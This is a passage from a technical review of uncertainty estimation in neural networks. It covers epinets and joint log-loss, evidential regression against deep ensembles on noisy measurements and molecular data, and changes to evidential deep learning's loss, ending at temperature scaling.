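CIFAR-10 results predict ImageNet results poorly. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked every combination of method and uncertainty score on both datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.5 or less for nine of the thirteen tasks. The correlation was 0.61 for ECE, 0.52 for error detection, 0.22 for accuracy and 0.08 for predicting annotator disagreement. The best method also differed between the datasets on nine tasks.

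They conclude that researchers should test methods at the scale at which they intend to use them. I have reservations about the figures, because dataset size was not the only thing that changed and many of the methods were nearly tied.

The ImageNet networks were pretrained, while the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights. EDL had a different penalty on each dataset, and the annotators' labels came from different procedures. Chance can also reorder methods whose scores differ by 0.01. A low rank correlation therefore shows only that the ranking on CIFAR-10H, one small dataset, may not hold elsewhere, not that the methods behave differently on larger images.

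### Predicting several labels together

Osband and colleagues judge epinets mainly by joint log-loss, the negative logarithm of the joint probability that a model assigns to the labels of several inputs. For an epinet, this joint probability is the product of the labels' probabilities at a single value of the index z, averaged over many values of z.

Take two photographs of animals from the same burrow, which could be hares or rabbits. Model A predicts 50% hare for each photograph at every index. Model B predicts 80% hare for both photographs at half of its indices and 20% for both at the other half. Each model gives a single photograph a 50% chance of showing a hare, but their joint predictions differ:

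| Labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hares | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Both rabbits | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Hare, then rabbit | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Rabbit, then hare | 0.25 | 0.16 |

If both animals are hares, the joint log-loss is 1.39 for model A and 1.08 for model B. If they differ, the loss is still 1.39 for model A but 1.83 for model B. Model B therefore does better on average if the two labels agree more than about 59% of the time. Accuracy, top-label ECE and ordinary log-loss cannot distinguish the models.

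Osband and colleagues prove that this difference can matter for decisions. In the smallest case of their proof, someone labels both photographs and wins only if exactly one label is right. If the animals are known to be the same species, answering "hare" for one and "rabbit" for the other always wins. Multiplying separate 50% predictions makes all four possible answers look equally good, so someone relying on that calculation wins only half the time, the same as by guessing at random.

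The proof extends to any even number of labels, but the loss shrinks as the number grows. With ten labels, random guessing still gets 90% of the best possible reward. A companion theorem limits the reward lost by acting on a good joint prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence between the true and predicted joint distributions, so a divergence of 0.02 means a loss of at most 0.2. These results concern decisions that depend on several labels at once. For a decision about one image, its ordinary class probabilities are enough.

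### Epinets against ensembles and SNGP

On ImageNet, an epinet added to a frozen ResNet-50 had a lower joint log-loss than an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s, with fewer total parameters than two ResNet-50s. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy or ordinary log-loss. Osband and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They made the comparison reasonably fair by tuning each competing method from Uncertainty Baselines for joint log-loss, as long as its ordinary log-loss did not get worse than the published figure. They also added a constant to rescale SNGP's sampled class scores. This improved SNGP significantly, but its joint predictions were still worse than those of an ensemble of ten, and its accuracy was clearly below that of the other methods. Differences in training probably account for part of the accuracy gap, since SNGP was only 0.2 points less accurate than a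 plain network in the ImageNet results of Fortuin and colleagues.

The strongest competitor was a heteroscedastic network, which has a noise layer and came close to the ensemble of 100. Osband and colleagues point out that one can write it as a kind of epinet. If the same random draw is used for every image in a batch, the draw acts as an index, and noise meant to represent random labels produces correlated predictions.

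The synthetic test is closer to a study of label noise. Random networks with two hidden layers generate two-class problems with 2, 10 or 100 input dimensions, between 1 and 1,000 training examples per dimension, and three levels of label randomness. After tuning, all the methods made ordinary predictions about equally well, but the epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 while using much less computation. Osband and colleagues average the scores over all the problems, so the results do not show how the epinet's advantage changes with noise.

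### Copies of an image with copies of its label

Two randomly chosen photographs usually have unrelated labels, so a joint prediction for them reveals little. Osband and colleagues therefore use dyadic sampling. They take two images, draw ten inputs from this pair with replacement, so that each image appears about five times, and score the joint prediction for all ten labels.

ImageNet supplies only one label per image, so every copy of an image has the same label. A model that has learned how annotators disagree can therefore score worse than one that hasn't. Suppose annotators split 50/50 between two classes. A model that has learned this split gives any particular sequence of five labels a probability of 1/32, for a loss of 3.47. A model that is certain of one class at half of its indices and certain of the other class at the rest gives five identical labels a probability of 1/2, for a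 loss of 0.69.

The test therefore favours the model that wrongly represents ambiguity as ignorance. Five independent annotators would all agree only one time in 16, and that model's loss would be infinite whenever they disagreed.

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that exact repeats look artificial and that a model could exploit them. They reran the test with randomly cropped and flipped copies and got similar results. But the altered copies kept the original label, so the rerun did not test the effect of disagreement between labels.

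Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Dividing the epinet's class scores by a constant below 1 after training improved its performance, and joint log-loss improved the most. This makes the prediction at each index more certain, which helps when copied labels always agree. The large advantage on ImageNet is therefore good evidence that epinets produce strongly correlated predictions, but much weaker evidence that the variance has the right size when labels are noisy. On CIFAR-10H, the jointly trained epinet's variance was far too small.

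### Altered and unfamiliar images

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* tests the ImageNet epinets on three harder datasets. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside the 1,000 classes the models were trained on, and ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded images. The paper compares the epinets with plain ResNets and with ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 ResNet-50s.

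On ImageNet-A, as on ImageNet-C, the epinet had a clear advantage in joint log-loss, but its other gains were small. Its accuracy was below 10%, about the same as its base network's. On ImageNet-O, it detected unfamiliar objects slightly better than the other models but not much better than chance. The plain networks and ensembles were more confident about the unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones.

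On ImageNet-C, the ensemble's top-label ECE got worse as members were added. Rescaling the class scores to make predictions more confident helped the larger ensembles, which suggests that averaging had made them underconfident. Fortuin and colleagues saw a similar effect with SNGP ensembles.

The paper concludes that ensembles are not competitive for their size on the usual robustness measures. It compares many copies of a ResNet-50 with fewer but deeper networks, up to ResNet-200, and doesn't include ensembles of deeper networks, so part of the difference comes from depth. ImageNet-A also puts ensembles of ResNet-50s at a disadvantage because its pictures were chosen to fool that architecture.

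Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores distinguish degraded ImageNet pictures from clean ones. The Mahalanobis method was best at the second of five levels of degradation, which it had trained on, but deep ensembles did better than it at the third. The worst method at the second level, with an AUROC of 0.675, used the same spectral normalisation as SNGP, so constraining the layers to preserve distances is evidently not enough to detect this kind of change.

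### How the measure decides the winner

The choice of uncertainty score can change the result even when the predictions are identical. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) represented the same predictions, from one ensemble or Bayesian network, both as a distribution and as a set of plausible probabilities. They scored each representation with three measures, using six models and ten runs of each. Neither representation was consistently better across the measures. They left out Dirichlet models such as EDL because there is no principled way to derive them from the same predictions.

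Two common uncertainty scores, variance and the epistemic part of the entropy, can rank the same images differently. For example, two ensemble members might put the probability of a class at 50% and 70% for one image, and at 1% and 15% for another. The variance is higher for the first image, at 0.010 against 0.005. The epistemic part of the entropy is higher for the second, at 0.039 against 0.021, because entropy changes quickly when a probability is near 0 or 1. A system that refers the more uncertain image to a person would choose a different image under each score.

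Top-label ECE ignores the variance of the ensemble members' predictions. Hoarau designed his epistemic calibration error to include it. For two-class problems, he groups inputs by the predictions of all the ensemble members. In each group, he calculates the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the observed frequency of class 1. The error is the average absolute difference between this squared distance and the members' variance.

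The variance cancels out of this comparison. Suppose three members predict 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a group in which 80% of the labels are class 1. The average squared distance from 0.8 is 0.0167 and the variance is 0.0067, so the difference is 0.01. If the members predict 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the two figures are 0.0367 and 0.0267, and the difference is again 0.01, which equals (0.8 − 0.7)², the squared calibration error of the average prediction. This is the usual bias–variance identity, and it holds for any set of predictions.

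A model whose average prediction is calibrated within each group therefore gets a perfect score, even if it reports no variance at all.

When Hoarau added noise to simulated training data, the error of a random forest rose almost tenfold. By the same identity, this shows that the forest's average predictions became less calibrated within groups, not that its variance became less accurate. Increasing the training set from 10 examples to more than 50 reduced the error from 0.07 to 0.007. These errors are squared, so they correspond to typical calibration gaps of about 0.26 and 0.08.

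The groups also have to be coarse in practice, because five members with ten intervals for each prediction give 100,000 possible groups, ten times the number of CIFAR-10 test images. Hoarau acknowledges this limitation and reports satisfactory results with a small number of groups. However, wide groups can penalise disagreement between members even when the model is calibrated. Suppose two members predict 0.4 and 0.6 for half the inputs in a group, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other half. If half of each kind are class 1, the model is calibrated, and each member's average prediction matches the observed frequency. The squared distance is 0 but the average variance is 0.01, so the estimated error is 0.01. If both members always predicted 0.5, the estimated error would be 0.

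The biased coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, allow a direct comparison of the measures. Each of the four models in the table has two equally likely indices, whose predictions lie equally far above and below 50% heads, so the models all predict 50% for every coin and differ only in their variance. The joint log-loss is for two labels, which are either independent tosses of the same coin or one toss counted twice.

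| Reported variance | Top-label ECE | Hoarau's error | ECE-2 | Joint log-loss, independent tosses | Joint log-loss, one toss copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | Infinite | 0.69 |

All four models score perfectly on top-label ECE and Hoarau's error. ECE-2 and the joint log-loss for independent tosses are both best at the correct variance of 0.16. If the joint log-loss is computed on a copied toss instead, the model that is completely certain at every index scores best, even though its loss is infinite when two real tosses of a coin differ.

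## Evidential regression against ensembles when measurements are noisy

When the target is a number, label noise is measurement error. A chemist who measures the solubility of one compound twice gets two slightly different values, and a network trained on such data has to estimate both the true value and the size of the error. Real datasets rarely include the true noise variance, as *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so tests of how well a method estimates it mostly use simulated data.

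Deep ensembles need little change for regression. The average of the members' variances estimates the noise, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Evidential learning needs a different distribution and loss for regression than for classification, and the regression loss fails in a different way. The studies that compare the two methods on noisy measurements leave out SNGP and epinets.

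### Four outputs for one number

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that each measurement comes from a Gaussian with an unknown mean μ and an unknown variance σ². Their network outputs the four parameters γ, ν, α and β of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which is a distribution over pairs of μ and σ². To sample from it, one draws σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution set by α and β, then draws μ from a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. The parameters give

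prediction = γ,  noise variance = β / (α − 1),  epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν, just as the squared standard error of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of measurements. So ν works like the number of imaginary measurements the prediction is based on. With a noise variance of 4 and ν = 16, the epistemic variance is 0.25.

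Averaging over μ and σ² gives a Student t-distribution for the next measurement, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loss is the negative logarithm of its density at the measured value y, plus the penalty

λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α).

The penalty raises the loss when the network assigns a lot of evidence to a wrong prediction. Amini and colleagues could not reuse the penalty from classification, because the KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with no evidence is undefined. They report that setting the penalty's weight, λ, to 0 makes the network overconfident and that a large λ inflates its uncertainty.

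On seven of nine standard datasets, evidential regression had a lower average log-loss than a five-member ensemble, although most of the differences were small compared with their margins of error. Its accuracy was similar, and it was about three to four times as fast. But log-loss measures only how well the method predicts the next measurement with noise and lack of knowledge combined, not whether it divides the uncertainty correctly between them.

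### The data do not determine the division

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, object that the data cannot determine all four parameters. The t-distribution depends on γ, on α and on the squared width

w² = β(1 + ν) / (να).

Since β and ν enter only through w, a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The three settings below all have α = 2 and w = 3, so they give every possible measurement the same probability:

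| ν | β | Noise variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 16.36 | 18 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 9 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |

The data determine the total uncertainty, but the likelihood does not determine the share that counts as noise, ν/(1 + ν). The penalty does not fix this, because it always favours a smaller ν. At the exact minimum, ν would go to zero and the method would classify all the measurement error as epistemic uncertainty. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025), which also uses evidential regression, acknowledges the same identifiability problem.

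Meinert and colleagues then asked why the method still gives sensible-looking results. They repeated a test from the original paper, in which the target is x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, using 1,000 points and 50 networks. Amini and colleagues had reported that the method captured the noise accurately within the training range, but in the repetition the noise estimate peaked at about 0.7. The networks ended up with α roughly near 2 and w roughly near 3. At those values, an estimate of 0.7 means only about 3% of the total variance counted as noise.

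The epistemic estimate rose outside the training range, as it should. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the network fits each region. Large errors early in training push ν down quickly, and the push weakens as the fit improves, so ν ends up lowest where the network was slow to fit. The epistemic variance therefore mainly reflects how hard each region was to learn. They argue that its absolute value has no statistical meaning, but that comparisons between inputs can still be useful.

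One proposal is to interpret the outputs differently, with w as the standard deviation of the noise and 1/√ν as a relative indicator of ignorance. On the x³ data, w is close to the correct value of 3. The proposal also divides the error in the penalty by w, so that noisy regions do not automatically receive high epistemic uncertainty. In a test where the noise was ten times larger on one side of a narrow pulse than on the other, the original loss included some of the noise in the epistemic estimate. A related loss, which replaces the t-distribution with a Gaussian, made the estimate more symmetric.

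On a larger task, estimating depth from more than 27,000 indoor photographs, the original epistemic estimate was almost the same as w, so practitioners who used the estimate to find unfamiliar images were mostly using a measure of total spread. This can work because the predicted spread is often too large on unfamiliar inputs, but a plain network that outputs a mean and a variance gives much the same signal.

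### Recovering a known amount of noise

Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, tested both methods on data to which they had added noise. For evidential regression they used the revised loss and the revised noise estimate w, so their results are only weak evidence about the original version. Their ensemble had ten members, trained with a loss that gives extra weight to examples with a high predicted variance. Without this weighting, a network can reduce the loss from a poor prediction by predicting a high variance instead of improving the prediction.

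One task was a straight line, with 90,000 training points. The other was to add up the pixel values in simulated 32 × 32 galaxy images, with 4,500 for training. Nevin and colleagues added noise to either the target or the input, at levels intended to give the target a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. This makes 12 experiments per method.

Both methods gave higher noise estimates when the true noise was higher. Nevin and colleagues call an estimate calibrated if the true value lies within one standard deviation of the estimates across the test set. By this criterion, the ensemble's estimates were calibrated in seven experiments and those of evidential regression in two. On the straight line, the ensemble's estimates were slightly too high at a noise level of 0.01 and calibrated at 0.05 and 0.1. They were calibrated in three of the six image experiments. Evidential regression mostly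 overestimated the noise at 0.01 and underestimated it at 0.05 and 0.1.

However, these counts don't measure how large the errors are, because the criterion is easier to meet when the estimates vary more. If the truth is 0.1, estimates that average 0.098 and vary by 0.001 fail, while estimates that average 0.07 and vary by 0.04 pass.

Nevin and colleagues plot the recovered noise without listing the values, but they list the mean squared errors of the predictions at the lowest and highest noise levels. The table gives the square roots of these errors.

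| Task and place of the noise | Ensemble, noise 0.01 | Evidential, noise 0.01 | Ensemble, noise 0.1 | Evidential, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, target | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Line, input | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Images, target | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.093 |
| Images, input | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

The last row casts doubt on one of their conclusions. Both methods did worst on images with noisy pixels, especially at the highest level, where the supposed true noise was 0.1. That figure is the error from adding up all the noisy pixels. A network can do better by learning what galaxies look like and ignoring pixels that contain no light from them. No predictor can have an average squared error below the noise that remains once the input is known, so that noise was at most about 0.065. A method that reported 0.065 would have been right, but would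 be counted as underestimating the noise when compared with 0.1.

On the low-noise images, by contrast, the ensemble's typical error with noisy targets was 0.024, more than twice the noise, so most of its error came from a poor fit. A network that outputs a variance can include such errors in its noise estimate.

Noise can also be confined to one region. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2025) tested evidential regression and "repulsive" ensembles, whose training pushes the members apart, on networks that replace slow calculations in particle physics. Both methods identified places where the training data had numerical noise or gaps. This is evidence that they can locate a problem, which is easier than measuring its size. The same group had earlier found that repulsive ensembles were poorly calibrated in some regions.

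### Ensembles and evidential networks on molecules

*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (Gruich, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the original form of evidential regression with five-member ensembles on eight sets of molecules. Coverage is the share of test molecules whose measured value falls inside the model's 90% interval, so it should be 0.90. The errors are root mean squared errors divided by the standard deviation of the training labels, so always predicting the average would score about 1.

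| Dataset | Training molecules | Error, ensemble | Error, evidential | Coverage, ensemble | Coverage, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pKa (acidity) | 6,996 | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| HOPV (solar cell efficiency) | 272 | 1.437 | 0.849 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 1,210 | 0.515 | 0.549 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| CDK2 (enzyme inhibition) | 1,648 | 0.520 | 0.634 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
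| hERG (heart safety) | 6,690 | 0.447 | 0.628 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| ESOL (solubility) | 902 | 0.429 | 0.512 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Lipophilicity | 3,360 | 0.399 | 0.526 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | 513 | 0.711 | 0.625 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The ensemble was more accurate on five datasets, and the evidential network had better coverage on five. Neither method's coverage reached 0.90 on any of them. Gruich and colleagues call a dataset smooth if similar molecules tend to have similar properties, which is true of every dataset in the table except FreeSolv. On the seven smooth datasets, evidential coverage ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. If the errors are normally distributed, a coverage of 0.41 means the intervals were about a third of the width needed for 0.90 coverage, and 0.81 means they were about four fifths of it.

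Evidential coverage was within two percentage points of 0.90 on only two of the study's 16 datasets, and the study tested no ensemble on either. The network's errors on those two datasets were 0.97 and 0.86, so it had learned little about individual molecules, and it is easy to reach the target coverage with intervals nearly as wide as the whole range of labels.

The ensembles failed badly on HOPV and in one of the five runs on pKa. Gruich and colleagues attribute the HOPV failure to the small training set, but the evidential network learned from the same 272 molecules. The ensemble members must have trained poorly, because averaging their predictions cannot produce an error larger than their average error.

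The failed pKa run had an error of 1.21, against 0.49 to 0.66 in the others. Gruich and colleagues suggest that an unlucky start left the network in a collapsed state. But a network that collapsed to a constant near the average would have an error of only about 1, so even an ensemble of five such networks would not reach 1.21. If four members had errors of 0.6, the fifth would need an error of at least 3.65. It seems more likely that one or more members diverged.

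The ensembles were also at a disadvantage because their members minimised squared error and output no variance. Their intervals therefore reflected only disagreement between members and left out the measurement noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had advised against this shortcut. In *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which predicts forest biomass, training five networks to output a variance improved calibration substantially, but the errors were still 1.76 times as large as the reported uncertainty implied. Ensembles trained this way would probably have covered more of the molecules, though perhaps not 90%.

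The evidential intervals also depended on a constant, λ. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased coverage on CDK2 from 0.53 to 0.81. Gruich and colleagues say this did not reduce accuracy, but their figures imply that the network's error rose from 0.63 to about 0.66, a difference close in size to the variation between runs. They kept λ at 0.01 in the main comparison, so a user who tuned it could expect better coverage than the table shows.

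Gruich and colleagues have an interest in evidential regression doing well, since they propose an extension of it. Their method treats the labels of up to 50 similar training molecules as noisy measurements of the new molecule, and uses the evidential variances to decide how far to move the prediction. It reduced the error on 14 of 16 datasets, by a median of 19.4%. However, averaging the labels of the same training molecules gave a lower error than their main method on 11 datasets. The gain in accuracy is therefore mostly evidence that they chose those molecules well, and only weak evidence that the variances are right.

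A separate test supports the doubts about the epistemic estimate. Gruich and colleagues checked whether the estimate was higher for molecules built on unfamiliar chemical frameworks. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.60 on CDK2 and 0.45 on BACE, so on BACE the estimate tended to be slightly lower for the unfamiliar molecules.

### What carries over to classification

In evidential regression, both the t-distribution and the penalty treat errors above and below the prediction γ alike, so with symmetric noise the best γ is the true value, however noisy the measurements are. In classification, by contrast, the standard evidential loss moves probability to classes that no annotator chose. Good accuracy in regression therefore does not justify the classification loss, and the poor calibration of EDL on CIFAR-10H does not imply that evidential regression predicts poorly.

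The objection of Meinert and colleagues applies most closely to the version of EDL that minimises the ordinary log-loss of the mean without a penalty, because this loss also leaves the size of the parameters undetermined. The standard classification loss does determine the parameters, but the resulting values describe the labels badly.

Regression with one measurement per input has the same ambiguity as classification with one label per input. A measurement far from the prediction may be noisy, or the prediction may be wrong. Two independent measurements of the same input can distinguish these cases, as two labels can in classification.

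The ensemble results carry over less well to classification. In regression, each member has a separate output for the noise, which it can adjust without changing its prediction, whereas in classification the class probabilities also describe the noise. A classifier that is too confident about the class therefore also understates how much annotators disagree. An ensemble that recovers the noise around a straight line may still misjudge annotator disagreement. The regression tests also provide little evidence about corrupted labels, because symmetric measurement error leaves the average label correct, while wrong class labels change the frequencies that the network learns.

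## Repairs: changing the loss or adding a calibration step

Standard EDL differs from an ordinary classifier in its output layer, its measure of fit and its penalty on misleading evidence. Any of these could cause its errors, and several groups have changed them separately to find out. Ensembles usually predict well without such changes, so users repair them after training by fitting one or two constants to held-out labels.

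### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen and colleagues began by showing that several evidential losses are the same loss. Belief Matching, PostNet, NatPN and one version of Prior Networks have different justifications, including variational inference and rules for updating beliefs, but all four push the network's Dirichlet distribution towards the same target for each training example. The target has a parameter of 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. Prior Networks also train on unfamiliar inputs, for which the target is the uniform distribution.

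The squared-error loss also fits this scheme, but only without the exemption that standard EDL gives the labelled class. Shen and colleagues also found the error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero when it is minus infinity.

Training on increasingly large samples confirmed that more data do not reduce the epistemic uncertainty. Its average stayed almost constant while test accuracy rose.

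The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although the randomness of the labels does not depend on a training setting. If there are ten classes and annotators always agree, the labels have an entropy of 0, but the estimate calculated at the target is 1.93 for λ = 1, 0.43 for λ = 0.01 and 0.009 for λ = 0.0001.

EDL still often detects unfamiliar images well. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing it with an energy-based detector, a classifier trained to raise the sum of its exponentiated class scores on familiar inputs and lower it on unfamiliar ones. Evidential losses similarly push the Dirichlet sum S towards K + 1/λ on the training data, so a low S can indicate an unfamiliar input without measuring how much the network has learned about the label.

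Their ablations on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 consistently improved detection. Replacing the loss with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and the target's made little difference. The table gives AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 test images from unfamiliar or altered ones, averaged over four sets of such images, with mutual information as the uncertainty score.

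| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prior Network | 0.760 |
| EDL, squared error | 0.929 |
| Belief Matching | 0.943 |
| One network imitating 100 trained on all the data | 0.933 |
| One network imitating 100 trained on random subsets | 0.949 |

The Prior Network did worst even though it was the only one trained on unfamiliar images. Its results depended heavily on whether it used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values.

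The last row shows the remedy Shen and colleagues propose. They argue that a single network doesn't represent uncertainty about its weights, so its loss has to use an artificial target. They therefore train 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. With this method, epistemic uncertainty does fall as the training set grows.

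Prediction still takes one pass through one network, but the method requires training 101 networks. The gain over Belief Matching was only 0.006 on CIFAR-10, but it was clearer on CIFAR-100. The final network learns its uncertainty from disagreement among the other 100, so if they all smooth over the same structure, as in the simulation with fast waves, it predicts almost no uncertainty there.

These tests measure detection, not calibration, and they use the standard training labels. They also use a default λ of 0.0001, far below the recommended weight of 1. At this λ, when labels are split evenly between two of ten classes, the target gives each of the two a probability of 0.4996, with a total variance of about 0.00005. Such a small penalty therefore removes nearly all of the prediction error, but also nearly all of the variance.

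### Removing the penalty

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, changed three parts of standard EDL:

- They replaced the 1 that EDL adds to each class's evidence with an adjustable constant, w.
- They dropped the variance from the squared-error loss, leaving only the squared error of the mean prediction.
- They dropped the penalty.

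The constant w matters most when there are many classes. With 100 classes and w = 1, evidence of 100 for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of 101/200, or about 0.5. With w = 0.1, the probability is 0.91. A smaller w also raises the upper bound on the variance, from 0.25/(K + 1) to 0.25/(Kw + 1).

The experiment used a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well its uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from those in six other datasets. The detection score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation.

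| Version | Accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | 88.5% | 0.823 |
| Adjustable constant only | 89.3% | 0.838 |
| No variance term only | 88.3% | 0.824 |
| No penalty only | 90.2% | 0.845 |
| All three changes | 90.1% | 0.855 |

Removing the penalty accounted for all of the gain in accuracy and about two thirds of the gain in detection. Removing only the variance term had no clear effect, since detection varied by about 0.01 between runs.

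Another experiment suggests that the penalty lowers accuracy partly through its effect early in training. When Chen and colleagues fixed its weight at 1 from the start instead of raising it gradually, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 75.0%. Both networks trained on the same loss most of the time, so the location of that loss's minimum cannot explain the difference.

The penalty also reduced the average evidence for wrong classes on test images from 49 to 1.7. Chen and colleagues object that a badly written 3 resembles an 8, so a good classifier should find some evidence for 8. The same objection applies to any image whose label annotators disagree about.

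After all three changes, the loss is the ordinary squared error between the label and the mean prediction. Like the other losses without a penalty, it favours the correct label frequencies but not a meaningful variance. The changes should therefore improve ECE-1, but they give no reason to expect a good ECE-2.

The output layer is most of what remains of EDL. A softmax network trained with the same squared error had a detection score of 0.813. Replacing the exponential with softplus raised the score to 0.835, adding the constant alone raised it to 0.824, and doing both raised it to 0.855. Accuracy was about 90% in all four cases. The benefit therefore comes from how the network turns its outputs into probabilities, and does not depend on treating the result as a distribution over probabilities.

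An ordinary ensemble of five networks was more accurate than the modified EDL network, with an accuracy of 92.6% and a detection score of 0.845. An ensemble of five modified EDL networks reached 92.8% and 0.884, so the two approaches can be combined.

In the test that Chen and colleagues call noisy, they added noise to the test images, not to the labels. At a noise level of 0.1, the version that kept the penalty had an accuracy of 45.7%, compared with 44.2% without the penalty and 41.9% for standard EDL. Their main comparisons do not measure calibration, so the expected improvement in ECE-1 is a prediction from the formulas.

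### Examples that teach the network nothing

A likely reason a full penalty is so harmful early in training is that it pushes examples towards zero evidence, where EDL stops learning from them. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, demonstrated the problem on four handwritten digits. After 100 training steps, an EDL network with ReLU had learned two of them but assigned no evidence to the other two, and still had 50% accuracy. A softmax network quickly learned all four.

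Their repair adds a term to the loss:

−(K/S) × o, if o is below 0,

where o is the network's raw output for the labelled class, before the activation function. With no evidence, K/S is 1, so the term pushes the output up at full strength. The push weakens as evidence accumulates and stops when o reaches 0.

On CIFAR-100, switching the activation function from ReLU to softplus raised accuracy from 55.5% to 75.6%, while adding this term to the softplus model raised it only to 76.1%. On CIFAR-10, adding the term to the softplus model raised accuracy from 95.2% to 95.3%.

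The term helps much more when the penalty is strong or labels are scarce. With a penalty weight of 1, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.3% to about 70%. With the same weight and only five labelled images per class, it raised the accuracy of a pretrained network with softplus from 47.9% to 74.1%.

The term did not improve calibration in the same way. Pandey and colleagues found about the same top-label ECE with and without it for most penalty weights, but at a weight of 1, the ECE was 0.016 without it and 0.264 with it.

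The low ECE comes from a network that had partly collapsed. Such a network might give two thirds of the images an almost uniform prediction, which is right about 1% of the time, and classify the other third confidently and correctly. Its accuracy would then be about 34% and its ECE close to zero. The repaired network classifies twice as many images correctly but is severely underconfident, because the penalty still keeps its probabilities low.

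The extra term cannot do much about label disagreement either, because it switches off too early, at an output of 0. With softplus, that output corresponds to evidence of 0.69. Pandey and colleagues mainly use the log-loss of the mean. With that loss, the full penalty and labels split evenly between two of ten classes, the term raises the evidence for each of the two classes to 0.69. The probability of each rises only from 0.142 to 0.149, when it should be 0.5. Pandey and colleagues did not test noisy labels.

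### Training on the mean prediction

Hayta and colleagues found that, on recordings of 30 spoken words, training on the loss of the mean prediction did about as well as standard EDL. They also trained pairs of networks with and without the penalty. To compare uncertainty scores, they withheld the most uncertain predictions until 99.9% of the rest were correct. The last two columns give the share of all recordings that a network then accepted and classified correctly. One column uses the entropy of the prediction as the score, and the other uses EDL's u = K/S.

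| Network | Penalty | Accuracy | Accepted and correct, entropy | Accepted and correct, u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 97.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax | Yes | 96.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| EDL, expected log-loss | No | 96.7% | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| EDL, expected log-loss | Yes | 96.9% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| EDL, log-loss of the mean | None listed | 96.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The penalty made u much better at finding errors, probably because it removes evidence for all but one class. S then determines the whole prediction, and u ranks the recordings almost exactly as entropy does. In that case, u adds no information beyond the entropy. The entropy of an ordinary softmax network was the best at finding errors.

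This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that the penalty harms uncertainty estimates, but they tested detection of unfamiliar images, while Hayta and colleagues tested detection of errors on familiar kinds of input. The penalty's strength also differed. In the speech experiments, its weight was still rising when training ended and reached only about 0.5 for the log-loss and 0.33 for the squared error.

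The speech comparison also changed more than the penalty, since only the networks without the penalty used weight decay. The list of settings implies that the network in the last row of the table had no penalty either. If so, the penalty is not necessary for a useful u.

The experiments measure accuracy and how well the model withholds wrong predictions. They do not measure calibration error or include deliberately noisy labels, so they do not test whether the simpler loss gives better probabilities when annotators disagree.

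### Temperature scaling

A calibration step leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts its predictions. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for modern networks, divides every class score by a constant T before the softmax. In terms of probabilities, the adjusted prediction is

pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all classes. A value of T above 1 makes predictions less certain, and a value below 1 makes them more certain. The user picks the T with the lowest log-loss on held-out examples. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

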